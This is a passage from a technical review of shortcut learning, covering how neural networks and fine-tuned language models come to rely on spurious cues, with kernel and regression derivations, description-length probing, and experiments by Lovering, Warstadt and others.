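The derivation relies on the *neural tangent kernel*, a standard tool for very wide networks. When training corrects the output for one input, the outputs for other inputs also change, and the kernel gives the size of that change for each pair of inputs. In a sufficiently wide network the kernel stays fixed during training. Fazla and Hashemi assume that the kernel for a new example (*y*, *u*) and a training example (*y*′, *u*′) is

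*K* = β꜀*yy*′ + βₛ*uu*′

At the start, the network's expected output is zero, and each training example pushes towards its own label with a force of ½. The output for the new example therefore begins to change at a rate equal to the average of ½*y*′*K* over the training set. The product *y*′*y*′ is always 1, and *u*′*y*′ averages α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, so this rate is

½β꜀*y* + ½βₛ(2α − 1)*u*

If the cues disagree, *u* = −*y* and the two terms push the output in opposite directions. When the spurious term is larger, the output moves towards the wrong label. The network's loss on distinguishing examples is then, for a while, higher than if it gave each label a probability of one half, while its loss on all other examples falls.

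With 95% agreement, as in Waterbirds, the spurious cue leads if it is more than 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as strong as the target cue. With 75% agreement, it has to be more than 1/0.5 = 2 times as strong. So a very reliable spurious cue can lead even if it is only slightly easier to extract.

In this derivation, β is a strength in the kernel, and the inequality compares the cues' *contributions to the output*. Fazla and Hashemi also test it on a linear model, where β is the size of each cue's input, and there the same inequality compares *weights*. To keep the two meanings apart, call the input sizes *b*. The model receives *b*꜀*y* and *b*ₛ*u* and multiplies them by weights that start at zero. With the logistic loss, the first gradient step changes the weights in proportion to

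½*b*꜀ for the target cue and ½*b*ₛ(2α − 1) for the spurious cue

A cue's contribution to the output is its weight times its input size, so the contributions change in proportion to

½*b*꜀² and ½*b*ₛ²(2α − 1)

| Agreement rate α | Size ratio *b*ₛ/*b*꜀ above which the spurious weight leads | Size ratio above which the spurious contribution leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

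The model's answer depends on the contributions of the two inputs. At α = 0.75, a spurious input 1.5 times the size of the target input does not satisfy *b*ₛ(2α − 1) > *b*꜀, but after one step the model gets every distinguishing example wrong. Fazla and Hashemi report that the behaviour of their linear model changes where their inequality predicts, but in this calculation the initial change comes at a lower ratio of spurious to target input size. The two thresholds are close when agreement is high.

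Frequency fits into the same calculation. In the last section, the first step for a cue with frequency *f* and reliability *r* was proportional to *f*(2*r* − 1). If the cue's input has size *b*, the first step in its contribution, in the examples where it is present, is proportional to

*b*²*f*(2*r* − 1)

So a cue that is twice as large but only a quarter as common gets off to an equally fast start.

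### Why linear models end up nearly unbiased

The threshold also applies to linear models. This is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are almost free of shortcut bias, because the threshold describes the start of training and that finding is based on bias measured at the end.

In a linear model with no penalty on its weights, the size of an input affects only how fast the model learns. If an experimenter multiplies a cue by 64, the model can divide that cue's weight by 64 and make the same predictions, so the best predictions stay the same. In the logistic model, for example, an independent cue's final contribution is ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), whatever its size.

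In Fazla and Hashemi's setting, the target cue is never wrong, so a linear model with logistic loss can keep increasing the target's contribution without limit. The spurious cue's contribution approaches ½ln(α/(1 − α)), or about 1.5 when the cues agree on 95% of examples. The target's contribution eventually overtakes it, and the model gets the examples where the cues disagree right. This can take a long time if the target's input is very small, because a cue's contribution grows at a rate proportional to the square of its input's size. Stopping training early could therefore leave a linear model with a large bias towards the spurious cue.

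### The kernel account of the nonlinear bias

Hermann and colleagues also use the neural tangent kernel to explain why nonlinear networks keep the bias. They write the trained network's output as a sum of *eigenfunctions*, which are patterns the network learns independently of one another, each at its own speed. They then rescale one cue slightly and calculate how much the trained function changes direction. If the function responds more strongly to changes in one cue than in the other, they count it as biased towards that cue.

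For a two-layer linear network, the response to both cues is always the same. For a ReLU network, the first eight derivatives of the response are equal for the two cues, and the ninth differs by an amount that has the same sign as

*a*ₛ²μₛ² − *a*꜀²μ꜀²

The network is therefore more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and mean. If the cues are equally reliable, that is always the more amplified one. If the spurious cue is 85% reliable and the target cue 90%, the network is more sensitive to the spurious cue when that cue's amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times the target cue's.

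The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size in a trained network. It also depends on strong assumptions: the network is infinitely wide, a quadratic curve replaces the true ReLU kernel, and the noise in each cue is very small. With so little noise, both cues would almost always be right, which was not the case in the experiments.

The result for linear networks is also weaker than it looks. Under these assumptions a linear network has a single eigenfunction, which weights each hidden number by *a*²μ and so strongly favours the amplified cue. The measure still shows no bias, because rescaling a cue changes the function's height but not its direction. The argument about rescaled weights probably better explains why the linear networks in the experiments were nearly unbiased.

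### Penalties and noise can bias linear models too

Once training penalises large weights, rescaling an input can change how much a model relies on it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression with a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. To measure reliance on the spurious part of an input, they replace the target part with one from an unrelated example and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the spurious part. It is also zero on average without a penalty, given enough data to determine the weights, but is generally positive with a moderate penalty.

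A case with only two inputs shows the mechanism. Suppose the label equals the target input, which has a variance of 1, apart from some random noise. The spurious input has size *b* and a correlation ρ with the target. With plenty of data, the covariance is

λρ²*b*² / [(1 + λ)(*b*² + λ) − ρ²*b*²]

For ρ = 0.6 and λ = 0.8, it is 0.10 when the inputs have equal size and 0.16 when the spurious input is twice as large. Without the penalty, it is zero whatever the size. A larger input needs a smaller weight to make the same contribution, so using it incurs a smaller penalty.

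Bombari and Mondelli treat a cue as simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions. When they spread the background's variation more evenly across directions in photographs of boats and trucks, the regression learned less from the background. They also prove that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where a larger penalty means more reliance on the spurious cue. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data will therefore tend to choose a model that relies somewhat on that cue.

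Their theory also suggests why nonlinear networks behave differently from linear ones. They analyse a network with a fixed random first layer, a trainable second layer and many more parameters than examples. Even without an explicit penalty, such a network makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a positive λ. In one experiment, tanh units corresponded to a λ of about 0.05 and the network clearly relied on the spurious cue, while almost linear units corresponded to about 0.005 and the network hardly relied on it. The theory does not fully cover ordinary networks, which also train their first layer. However, a two-layer network trained in the usual way still relied on the spurious cue when the penalty was close to zero.

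Noise brings frequency back into the final solution. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained with squared error on data that form clusters. The network learns the directions of large clusters faster, and these directions can also keep more influence after training has converged. Suppose every example contains one of two cues, both of which are always right when present. The cues lie in different directions and have size *b*, and every direction also contains noise with variance *v*. The formula of Lim and colleagues then gives a cue with frequency *f* a final contribution of

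*fb*² / (*v* + *fb*²)

For cues of size 1 with frequencies of 90% and 10%, the contributions are 0.78 and 0.29 if *v* is 0.25, and 0.99 and 0.91 if *v* is 0.01. When a cue is absent, the model still receives noise from its direction. For a rare cue, most of the input from that direction is noise, so the model gives the direction less weight. In the logistic model, an absent cue contributed zero, which is why frequency had no effect on its final weight.

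The product *fb*² also appears in the first-step formula, so with noisy inputs the factors that make a model learn a cue quickly at first also increase the cue's final contribution. Lim and colleagues warn that a cue's *weight* can shrink as its size grows, which they think limits how well learning speed can predict final influence. In this example, however, the contribution still rises with size.

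Lim and colleagues also criticise the assumption of very small noise in the theory of Hermann and colleagues, because it removes this effect of cluster size. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed spectral decoupling, which penalises large network outputs, as a remedy for gradient starvation, and it restored the curved boundary in their crescent example. But Lim and colleagues show that controlling the size of a network's outputs may not be enough to remove a bias. They prove that, as this penalty grows, a linear network's boundary approaches the one it would learn with squared error, which can still favour the larger clusters.

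Real data come without known amplifications, so researchers must estimate how easy a cue is to extract from a model's behaviour. Studies in later sections do this for pretrained language models, or use description length to measure simplicity. Lim and colleagues measure how closely labels match the patterns that the network's kernel learns fastest. On Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, labels based on the shortcut scored higher than the true labels. However, they chose those shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so the comparison does not show that the measure could have identified the shortcut in advance. In a cleaner test, they used handwritten digits with a patch in the corner of some images, and the patch's score rose when they widened it from one pixel to seven.

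## Grammar cues in fine-tuned language models

BERT fine-tuned to judge grammar can extract some cues more easily than others, depending on what it learned in pretraining. Lovering and colleagues measured how easily it extracts each cue and asked whether this predicts how many distinguishing examples a model needs before it stops relying on a spurious cue.

Their hypothesis is that reliance depends on two quantities. One is the evidence against the spurious cue, which is the share *p* of spurious-only examples in the design from the first section. The other is the relative ease of the target cue:

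relative ease = MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*)

MDL(*s*) and MDL(*t*) are the description lengths of the spurious and target cues, in bits. An easier cue has a shorter description length, so a ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) above 1 means the target cue is easier. The higher the ratio, the fewer spurious-only examples the model should need.

### Measuring ease in bits

The accuracy of a probe trained to detect a cue in a model's internal representations can be a misleading measure of how easily the cue can be extracted. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to recognise parts of speech. They also trained probes on a nonsense version of the task, in which each word had a randomly chosen tag. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the nonsense ones, presumably because the probe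 was large enough to memorise each word's tag.

Voita and Titov instead count the bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. If both share a probe that gives the right label a probability of *q*, the label costs −log₂ *q* bits. That is one bit when the probe is guessing between two labels and about 0.0145 bits when it gives the right one a probability of 99%. The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the two build it up as they go:

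1. They divide the examples into eleven blocks. The first ends at 0.1% of the dataset, and each later block ends about twice as far in as the one before, until the last reaches the end.
2. The sender transmits the labels of the first block at the cost of guessing.
3. Both train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block.
4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until the last block.

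If the blocks end at examples *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S and there are *K* possible labels, the total is

MDL = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of examples *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁)

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples and the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1.

Suppose a probe learns each of two cues from 2,000 sentences. It guesses at first, then gives the right label a probability of 99% after 32 examples for one cue and after 500 for the other. The description length is 32 + 1,968 × 0.0145 ≈ 61 bits for the first cue and 500 + 1,500 × 0.0145 ≈ 522 bits for the second. Final accuracy is the same for both, but one description length is more than eight times the other. In the ELMo experiment, the description length was 302 kilobits for the nonsense tags and 173 for the real ones, so it ranked the two tasks correctly, while accuracy did not. Researchers still use this code. *Enhancing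 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that it gives much tighter estimates than the main alternative, which adds an explicit term for the probe's weights.

Lovering and colleagues changed the method by training all of the language model's weights instead of freezing them and training a probe on top. Their description lengths therefore measure how quickly the model learns a cue during fine-tuning when no other cue competes with it.

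### Four target cues in number sequences

Lovering and colleagues first tested an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, without pretraining it. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the spurious cue was the presence of the number 2. They used training sets of 200,000 sequences, varied *p* from 0% to 50%, and repeated this for four target cues.

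| Target cue | MDL(*t*), kilobits | Relative ease |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Begins with a duplicate | 176 | 0.0024 |
| Has an adjacent duplicate anywhere | 242 | 0.0015 |
| First number equals last | 398 | 0.0009 |

When the target cue was "contains a 1", the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training sequences were spurious-only (containing a 2 but not the target cue). It did not learn the intended rule for "first number equals last", even when a large share of the sequences were spurious-only. With enough spurious-only sequences, networks did learn to detect the harder target cues in sequences that also contained a 2, but they still failed on sequences that had the target cue and no 2.

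This supports the hypothesis only broadly. Relative to the spurious cue, the easiest target cue is more than 500 times easier than the next one, and without cues in between, we can't tell whether the relationship is gradual. The larger description lengths are also hard to interpret. Encoding 200,000 yes-or-no labels by guessing takes 200 kilobits, and two of the cues have description lengths above that. Lovering and colleagues traced this to overfitting, since classifiers trained on the small early blocks made confident but wrong predictions about the later ones.

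### Twenty grammar datasets

The second test used English sentences generated from simple grammars. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the target cue was whether the sentence obeyed one of three rules:

- **Agreement (seven datasets).** The verb has to match its subject in number, as in "the girls are playing".
- **Negative polarity (four datasets).** Words such as "ever" need a suitable context, usually a negation. "No girl ever played" is grammatical and "a girl ever played" is not.
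- **Filler-gap (nine datasets).** A verb can lack its usual object if an earlier word such as "what" stands in for it. "I know what you recognized" is grammatical and "I know that you recognized" is not.

The spurious cues included particular words, sentence length, tense and whether a noun was singular. For example, if every grammatical sentence in training contains "no" or "not", a model could learn to label any sentence with a negation as grammatical. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" tests for this, because it has a negation but in the wrong place to allow "ever".

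Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and an LSTM in which only the word vectors (GloVe) were pretrained. Each training set had 2,000 sentences. They did 2,100 runs, covering every combination of 20 datasets, five models, seven values of *p* and three random seeds.

For each model and dataset, they recorded the lowest share of spurious-only examples at which the model's F-score on the test set exceeded 0.99. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted sentences that are grammatical) and recall (the share of grammatical sentences that are accepted). The test set had 1,000 sentences each from the "both", "neither" and "spurious only" cells. A model that follows only the spurious cue accepts 2,000 sentences, half of them wrongly, and scores 0.67. A model that makes no other errors can accept at most 20 of the 1,000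 spurious-only sentences and still score above 0.99.

The table shows how this minimum share correlated with different measures of ease across the 20 datasets. The figures are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. The last column replaces description length with a similar measure, the area under the validation loss curve.

| Model | Relative ease | MDL(*s*) alone | MDL(*t*) alone | Relative ease from loss curves |
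|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 | −0.72 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 | −0.81 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 | −0.56 |

All of the correlations in the first column are negative, as the hypothesis predicts. The easier the target cue was relative to the spurious one, the fewer spurious-only examples the model needed. When the target cue was much easier, models followed it even if the two cues always appeared together in training.

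For RoBERTa and GPT-2, however, the ease of the spurious cue alone predicts the minimum share almost as well as the ratio does. This is probably in part because the datasets use only three grammar rules but a wide range of spurious cues. For RoBERTa, description lengths vary from 8 to 21 bits for the target cues and from 3 to 45 bits for the spurious ones. The evidence that easy spurious cues need more counterexamples is therefore stronger than the evidence that the ratio is the right way to combine the two cues. The support for the ratio is clearest in T5.

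The differences between models are also uncertain. With 20 datasets, an approximate 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to −0.9 for BERT and from −0.1 to −0.8 for GPT-2, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because the datasets share three grammars. In their summary, Lovering and colleagues instead correlate relative ease with the average F-score over all values of *p*, which changes the order of the models. RoBERTa then comes first (0.83), followed by BERT (0.79), GPT-2 (0.73), T5 (0.57) and the GloVe LSTM (0.14). The GloVe results are hard to interpret because that model learned only 11 of the 20 target cues even without a competing cue. T5 needed more spurious-only examples than the other transformers, but this may be because Lovering and colleagues replaced the text output it had in pretraining with a classification layer.

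### From the curve to a forecast

To predict the minimum share for a new pair of cues, a practitioner would first need reference pairs with known relative ease and minimum share, measured on the same model. They would then measure MDL(*s*) and MDL(*t*) for the new pair, using datasets of the same size as for the reference pairs because description length grows with the number of examples. The ratio of the two locates the new pair on the reference curve, which gives its predicted minimum share.

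Suppose, in an invented example, that the new pair has a relative ease of 0.15, and that three reference pairs with a relative ease between 0.1 and 0.2 needed 5%, 10% and 10% of their training examples to be spurious-only. We would predict that a training set of 2,000 examples for the new pair needs 100 to 200 spurious-only examples. If it has only 20, the model will probably rely on the spurious cue.

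Such a forecast is coarse because Lovering and colleagues tested only seven shares. A pair with a recorded minimum of 5% may need anything from just over 1% to 5%. They also report how well relative ease fits the 20 pairs they studied, but not how well a curve fitted to some pairs predicts the rest. A cautious practitioner would train several models at the predicted share and test them on conflicting examples.

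Applying the curve to existing data is harder still, because a practitioner could look up either of two values of *p*. In Zhang and Pavlick's count of MNLI, 241 spurious-only pairs make up 0.06% of the training set, which is below the smallest non-zero share that Lovering and colleagues tested. But word overlap is about 90% reliable in MNLI, and in Lovering and colleagues' design a spurious cue has that reliability when *p* is about 5.3%. The curve predicts a much worse result at 0.06% than at 5.3%. BERT did rely on overlap, which fits the prediction at 0.06%, but it would also fit the one at 5.3% if the meaning of the sentences is hard enough to extract. The curve can't show which value to use, because the spurious cue's frequency and reliability changed together in the experiments behind it.

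### What spurious-only examples cannot teach

In the grammar experiments, every grammatical training sentence also had the spurious cue. The rule "accept a sentence if it has both cues" therefore fits the training data as well as the intended rule, whatever the value of *p*. The test set contained no target-only sentences either, so a model that learned this combined rule would still pass the 0.99 threshold. The minimum share shows when a model stops treating the spurious cue as sufficient, but not whether it will accept a grammatical sentence that lacks that cue. The number-sequence experiments suggest this matters, because the networks there failed on exactly the target-only examples.

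Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) had already studied both kinds of distinguishing example in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, using nearly the same target cues and sequences of numbers. They started with 200,000 sequences that had both cues or neither, then added between zero and 100,000 with only the spurious cue and between zero and 100,000 with only the target cue. They tried 100 combinations of these amounts and trained 1,191 LSTMs in total.

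Each kind of example mainly improved accuracy on examples of the same kind. In a regression with standardised variables, the number of spurious-only examples had an effect of 0.37 on spurious-only accuracy and no significant effect on target-only accuracy (0.03). The number of target-only examples had an effect of 0.46 on target-only accuracy and −0.14 on spurious-only accuracy.

The negative effect came mostly from small additions. Without any added examples, a network answered "yes" if the sequence contained a 2 and "no" otherwise. As the number of target-only examples rose to about 2,000, or 1% of the original set, target-only accuracy improved, but accuracy on sequences with neither cue fell by about as much. The network was no better at telling these two kinds of sequence apart and only answered "yes" more often when there was no 2. Beyond that point, accuracy rose on all four kinds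 of sequence, which requires detecting the target cue. A developer who adds a few counterexamples and then tests only on that kind of example could therefore mistake the early gain in accuracy for success.

How much adding spurious-only sequences helped depended on the target cue. With "contains a 1", one for every 10,000 sequences with both cues was enough. When the target cue was an adjacent duplicate and the training set had at most ten target-only sequences, adding spurious-only sequences did not improve target-only accuracy, however many were added. When target-only sequences made up about 1% of the set, adding spurious-only ones could make the results worse. Jha and colleagues suggest that the network then learned particular pairs of neighbouring numbers, which didn't help in the test because the test sequences used different numbers. So counterexamples are most likely to help when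 the target cue is fairly easy to extract and the training data already include examples of it without the spurious cue.

Jha and colleagues could not tell whether the threshold was 1% of the data or 2,000 examples. The minimum share is ambiguous in the same way, since 0.1% in Lovering and colleagues' study means 200 examples for the number sequences but only two for the grammar datasets. The two studies also disagree about which target cue is hardest. It was the adjacent duplicate for Jha and colleagues' LSTM, but "first number equals last" for Lovering and colleagues' LSTM. The two networks differed only in details such as the function applied at each hidden unit, so how hard each cue is may have to be measured again for each new model, even a closely related one.

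### Does ease of extraction cause reliance?

Lovering and colleagues note that their results do not show that ease *causes* a model to use a cue, because pairs of cues with different relative ease also differ in other ways. A better test would make one cue easier for the same model, for example by first training it on a related task, and then repeat the fine-tuning. The image experiments in the last section similarly made a circle's colour easier to extract by enlarging the circle, but grammar cues in language models may behave differently.

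The measure of ease is also uncomfortably similar to the outcome it predicts. Target-only sentences are often hard to write, so Lovering and colleagues measured MDL(*t*) in the language experiments by training the model to separate "both" sentences from spurious-only ones. The main experiment then measured how many spurious-only sentences the same model needs before it can separate them from "both" sentences. A cue that takes many examples to learn in the first task should take many in the second, whatever the mechanism. This overlap probably explains only part of the result, though, because MDL(*t*) alone correlates weakly with the minimum share. MDL(*s*), measured by separating spurious-only from "neither" sentences, correlates more strongly in most of the models.

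Probes on a frozen model would avoid some of this overlap, but they may be worse predictors. In tests on a small Qwen model (covered in a later section), *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* found only a weak correlation between the cues that win in probes and those that win in fine-tuning. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the internal features that a truth-detecting probe weights most heavily in Gemma 2 9B with those that most affect the model's own answers, and finds that the two rankings barely correlate (0.10). Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe.

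It also matters when ease of extraction is measured. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, compared ordinary BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI with models trained to rely less on spurious cues. One of the cues was whether the words of the second sentence appear in the same order in the first. The most effective method raised accuracy on pairs where this cue misleads from 6.5% to 57.6%, but the cue also became easier to extract: the number of bits needed for guessing, divided by the description length, rose from 3.2 to 4.7. Perhaps a model has to represent a cue well to discount it. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) reports the opposite pattern for gender: models tended to behave in a more biased way when gender was easier to extract from them. Lovering and colleagues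 measured ease before fine-tuning on the main task, so neither result contradicts theirs, but together the two results show that ease measured afterwards is an unreliable guide to reliance.

### Later tests and a result in the other direction

All the models in the grammar experiments predate 2021 and are tiny by current standards. More pretraining might change which cues are easy, as the next section discusses. Direct follow-ups have also used small models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023), described in a later section, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

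Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, tested BERT and RoBERTa on reading comprehension with several spurious cues at once. In one format, the model had to find the answer to a question in a passage, and three shortcuts always worked in the biased training sets: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence worded most like the question, or picking the only phrase of the right type, such as the only date. Both models relied most on the first sentence but learned a mixture of shortcuts. Forecasts for a single spurious cue may therefore miss part of what a model learns from real data.

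Shinoda and colleagues measured how easy each shortcut was to learn by calculating how many bits it took to encode the answers when only that shortcut worked. For BERT on SQuAD, a standard set of such questions, the first-sentence shortcut was the easiest at 4.65 kilobits, followed by similar wording (4.94) and answer type (5.75). This matches BERT's preference for the first sentence. The measure did not predict RoBERTa's preference on the same questions. Similar wording was easier for RoBERTa than the first-sentence shortcut (3.73 against 4.22 kilobits), but the model relied more on the first sentence.

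They then varied the share of training examples in which a shortcut fails, until BERT scored equally well on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails. The scores became equal at 70% for the first-sentence shortcut. On multiple-choice questions, they became equal at 80% for a word that often appears in particular answer options and at 90% for word overlap, the harder of those two shortcuts. For similar wording and answer type, the scores differed at almost every share. Easier shortcuts therefore needed fewer counterexamples, the opposite of the pattern for spurious cues in the grammar experiments.

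The different criteria may explain the conflict. Lovering and colleagues required near-perfect scores on sentences that a model could in principle classify without error. The other criterion is equal scores on two sets of questions, but questions whose wording differs from the passage are probably harder even for a model that uses no shortcut. If so, no share of counterexamples would close the gap. Equal scores also do not guarantee that a model ignores the shortcut. If the answer is outside the first sentence in 70% of the training questions, the model may learn to avoid that sentence, which could hide some remaining reliance on it.

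## More pretraining and the cues RoBERTa prefers

Lovering and colleagues compared many pairs of cues in a few pretrained models. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead kept the cues and the fine-tuning data fixed and varied the amount of pretraining RoBERTa received. They pretrained 12 models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia articles and e-books. They also tested RoBERTa-base, the released model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned all 13 models on datasets in which a grammatical cue and a surface cue always pointed to the same answer.

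### Twenty pairs of cues

The four grammatical cues were whether a sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, has an adjective, has a main verb ending in "-ing", or is a control construction. ("Sue is eager to sleep" is a control construction because Sue is eager. "Sue is likely to sleep" looks similar but is not one.) The five surface cues were whether the sentence starts with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", is longer than some limit, or is capitalized like a headline. Pairing each grammatical cue with each surface cue gives 20 tasks.

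In the test sentences, the two cues disagree. Warstadt and colleagues built these sentences from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by memorising templates. Their *linguistic bias score* is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical labels. Suppose the test has equal numbers of sentences with only the grammatical cue and with only the surface cue, and the model answers "yes" to a share *a* of the first kind and *b* of the second. Then

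score = (*a* − *b*) / √((*a* + *b*)(2 − *a* − *b*))

A model that always follows grammar scores +1, one that always follows the surface cue scores −1, and one with no preference scores 0. If a model labels half the sentences "yes", a score of 0.6 means that it follows grammar in 80% of all the sentences.

Some training sets also contained a few distinguishing examples, labelled according to the grammatical cue. Warstadt and colleagues call this *inoculation* (unrelated to inoculation prompting, which a later section covers). They replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with a mix of target-only and spurious-only sentences. If the two kinds are equally common, the surface cue's frequency stays at 50% and only its reliability falls, to 99.9%, 99.7% or 99%. This avoids a problem in Lovering and colleagues' design, where frequency and reliability changed together.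 Including target-only sentences also excludes the rule "accept a sentence if it has both cues", which would get them wrong.

Each model went through 267 fine-tuning runs, covering 20 tasks at four levels of inoculation and nine control tasks, all at three learning rates. The total across all models was 3,471 runs.

### Representing a cue and preferring it

The control tasks tested whether a model could use a cue when no other cue predicted the label. Most models scored close to the maximum on most cues, but models with less than 100 million words of pretraining did poorly on the adjective and control-construction cues. Warstadt and colleagues excluded runs with a cue if the same model, at the same learning rate, had scored below 0.7 on that cue's control task.

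The table shows what happened when the models had a choice.

| Pretraining text | Preference without inoculation | Inoculation share at which grammar overtakes the surface cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Surface | Change still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Often grammar, but still surface in many runs | Already changing at 0% |

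After pretraining on 100 million words, the models could use all four grammatical cues, but even models pretrained on 1 billion words still mostly followed the surface cue. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models first learn to represent these cues during pretraining, and learn to prefer them only much later.

Another possible explanation is that further pretraining keeps making grammatical cues easier to extract after accuracy on the control tasks has levelled off. The late change in preference would then be another example of Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis. The control tasks would not reveal this, because they show that a model can learn a cue from thousands of labelled sentences, but not how quickly it does so. Voita and Titov's work on description length showed that a model can reach similar accuracy on two cues even when one is much easier to extract. *When Do You Need Billions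 of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured description lengths in the same 12 models, but for a standard set of labelling tasks and not for these nine cues, so its results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

The turning point is also imprecise. It lies between 1 billion and 30 billion words, and only one model was pretrained on 30 billion. That model's pretraining text also included news and web pages, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for its preference.

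### Pairs that resist

The averages combine pairs of cues with very different results. Most models preferred grammar to sentence length even without inoculation. Capitalisation was much harder to overcome, and the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a" were in between. When the two cues were the irregular verb and capitalisation, RoBERTa-base needed 10 distinguishing sentences to follow the verb. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words did so reliably only with 100 such sentences, and those pretrained on 1 million words never did.

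Later results are also evidence against a simple rule that more text leads to a preference for grammar. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives linguistic bias scores for six of the 20 pairs, without inoculation. The winning model, ELC-BERT, learns how much of each earlier layer's output to feed into each layer.

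| Grammatical cue against surface cue | Llama 2 | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT (100 million words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction against "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 |
| Control construction against word order | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 |
| Main verb against "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 |
| Main verb against word order | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 |
| Adjective against "the" | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Adjective against word order | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 |
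| Average | −0.24 | −0.37 | 0.10 |

Llama 2 had far more pretraining than the other two, but its average is still negative. Llama 2 and ELC-BERT also have opposite preferences on five of the six pairs, so the ranking of models depends on the cues. RoBERTa-base scored −0.95 for the main verb against "the", although Warstadt and colleagues found that it usually preferred grammar in tasks with this surface cue. The challenge removed sentences with words missing from its small training corpus, and perhaps this or some detail of the fine-tuning changed the result.

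The scores also vary between runs. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023) reports an average of −0.26 for ELC-BERT over repeated fine-tuning runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The +0.10 in the table may therefore be partly due to chance. The same kind of model without the layer weighting averaged −0.42, and a RoBERTa trained on the same 100 million words averaged −0.66, so architecture seems to matter as well as the amount of text.

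### A theory of the starting preference

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study how earlier training affects fine-tuning in a network simple enough to solve exactly. In a *diagonal linear network*, each input passes through its own weight *w* in the first layer and its own weight *v* in the second, and the output is the sum of the results. We can think of each input as a cue, whose overall weight is the product *vw*. (A second, subtracted pathway allows negative weights and lets the output start at zero.)

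They train the network on one task, reset the second layer, and then train it on another task until it fits the data exactly. When the fine-tuning data are too few to determine the weights, many solutions fit, and the theory predicts which one training finds. They vary four things:

- the overlap between the cues that matter in pretraining and in fine-tuning
- the initial size of the weights, *c* = *w*² + *v*²
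- the relative size of the layers, λ = (*w*² − *v*²)/*c*, which is negative when the first layer starts out smaller
- the value γ to which they reset the second layer before fine-tuning

For γ = 0, earlier training affects the outcome through one number for each cue:

*h* = 2*c*(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/*c*)²))

where β is the cue's weight after pretraining. Among all the solutions that fit, fine-tuning finds the one with the lowest total penalty, where a cue with new weight *z* adds

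*q*(*z*) = (*h*/4) [1 − √(1 + (2*z*/*h*)²) + (2*z*/*h*) arcsinh(2*z*/*h*)]

This is about *z*²/(2*h*) when *z* is small compared with *h*, and grows almost in proportion to |*z*| when *z* is large. In both cases, a given weight is penalized less on a cue with a larger *h*.

Suppose two cues of equal size always agree in the fine-tuning data. At the minimum, the derivative of the penalty, ½ arcsinh(2*z*/*h*), must be the same for both cues, so their weights are proportional to their values of *h*. Suppose also that pretraining gives the old cue a weight of 1 and the new cue a weight of 0, and that λ = 0. If *c* is 0.001, the values of *h* are 2.002 and 0.004, and the old cue gets 99.8% of the weight. If *c* is 1, the values are 4.83 and 4, and the old cue gets 55%. A larger γ also makes the split more even, because it adds the same amount to both values of *h*.

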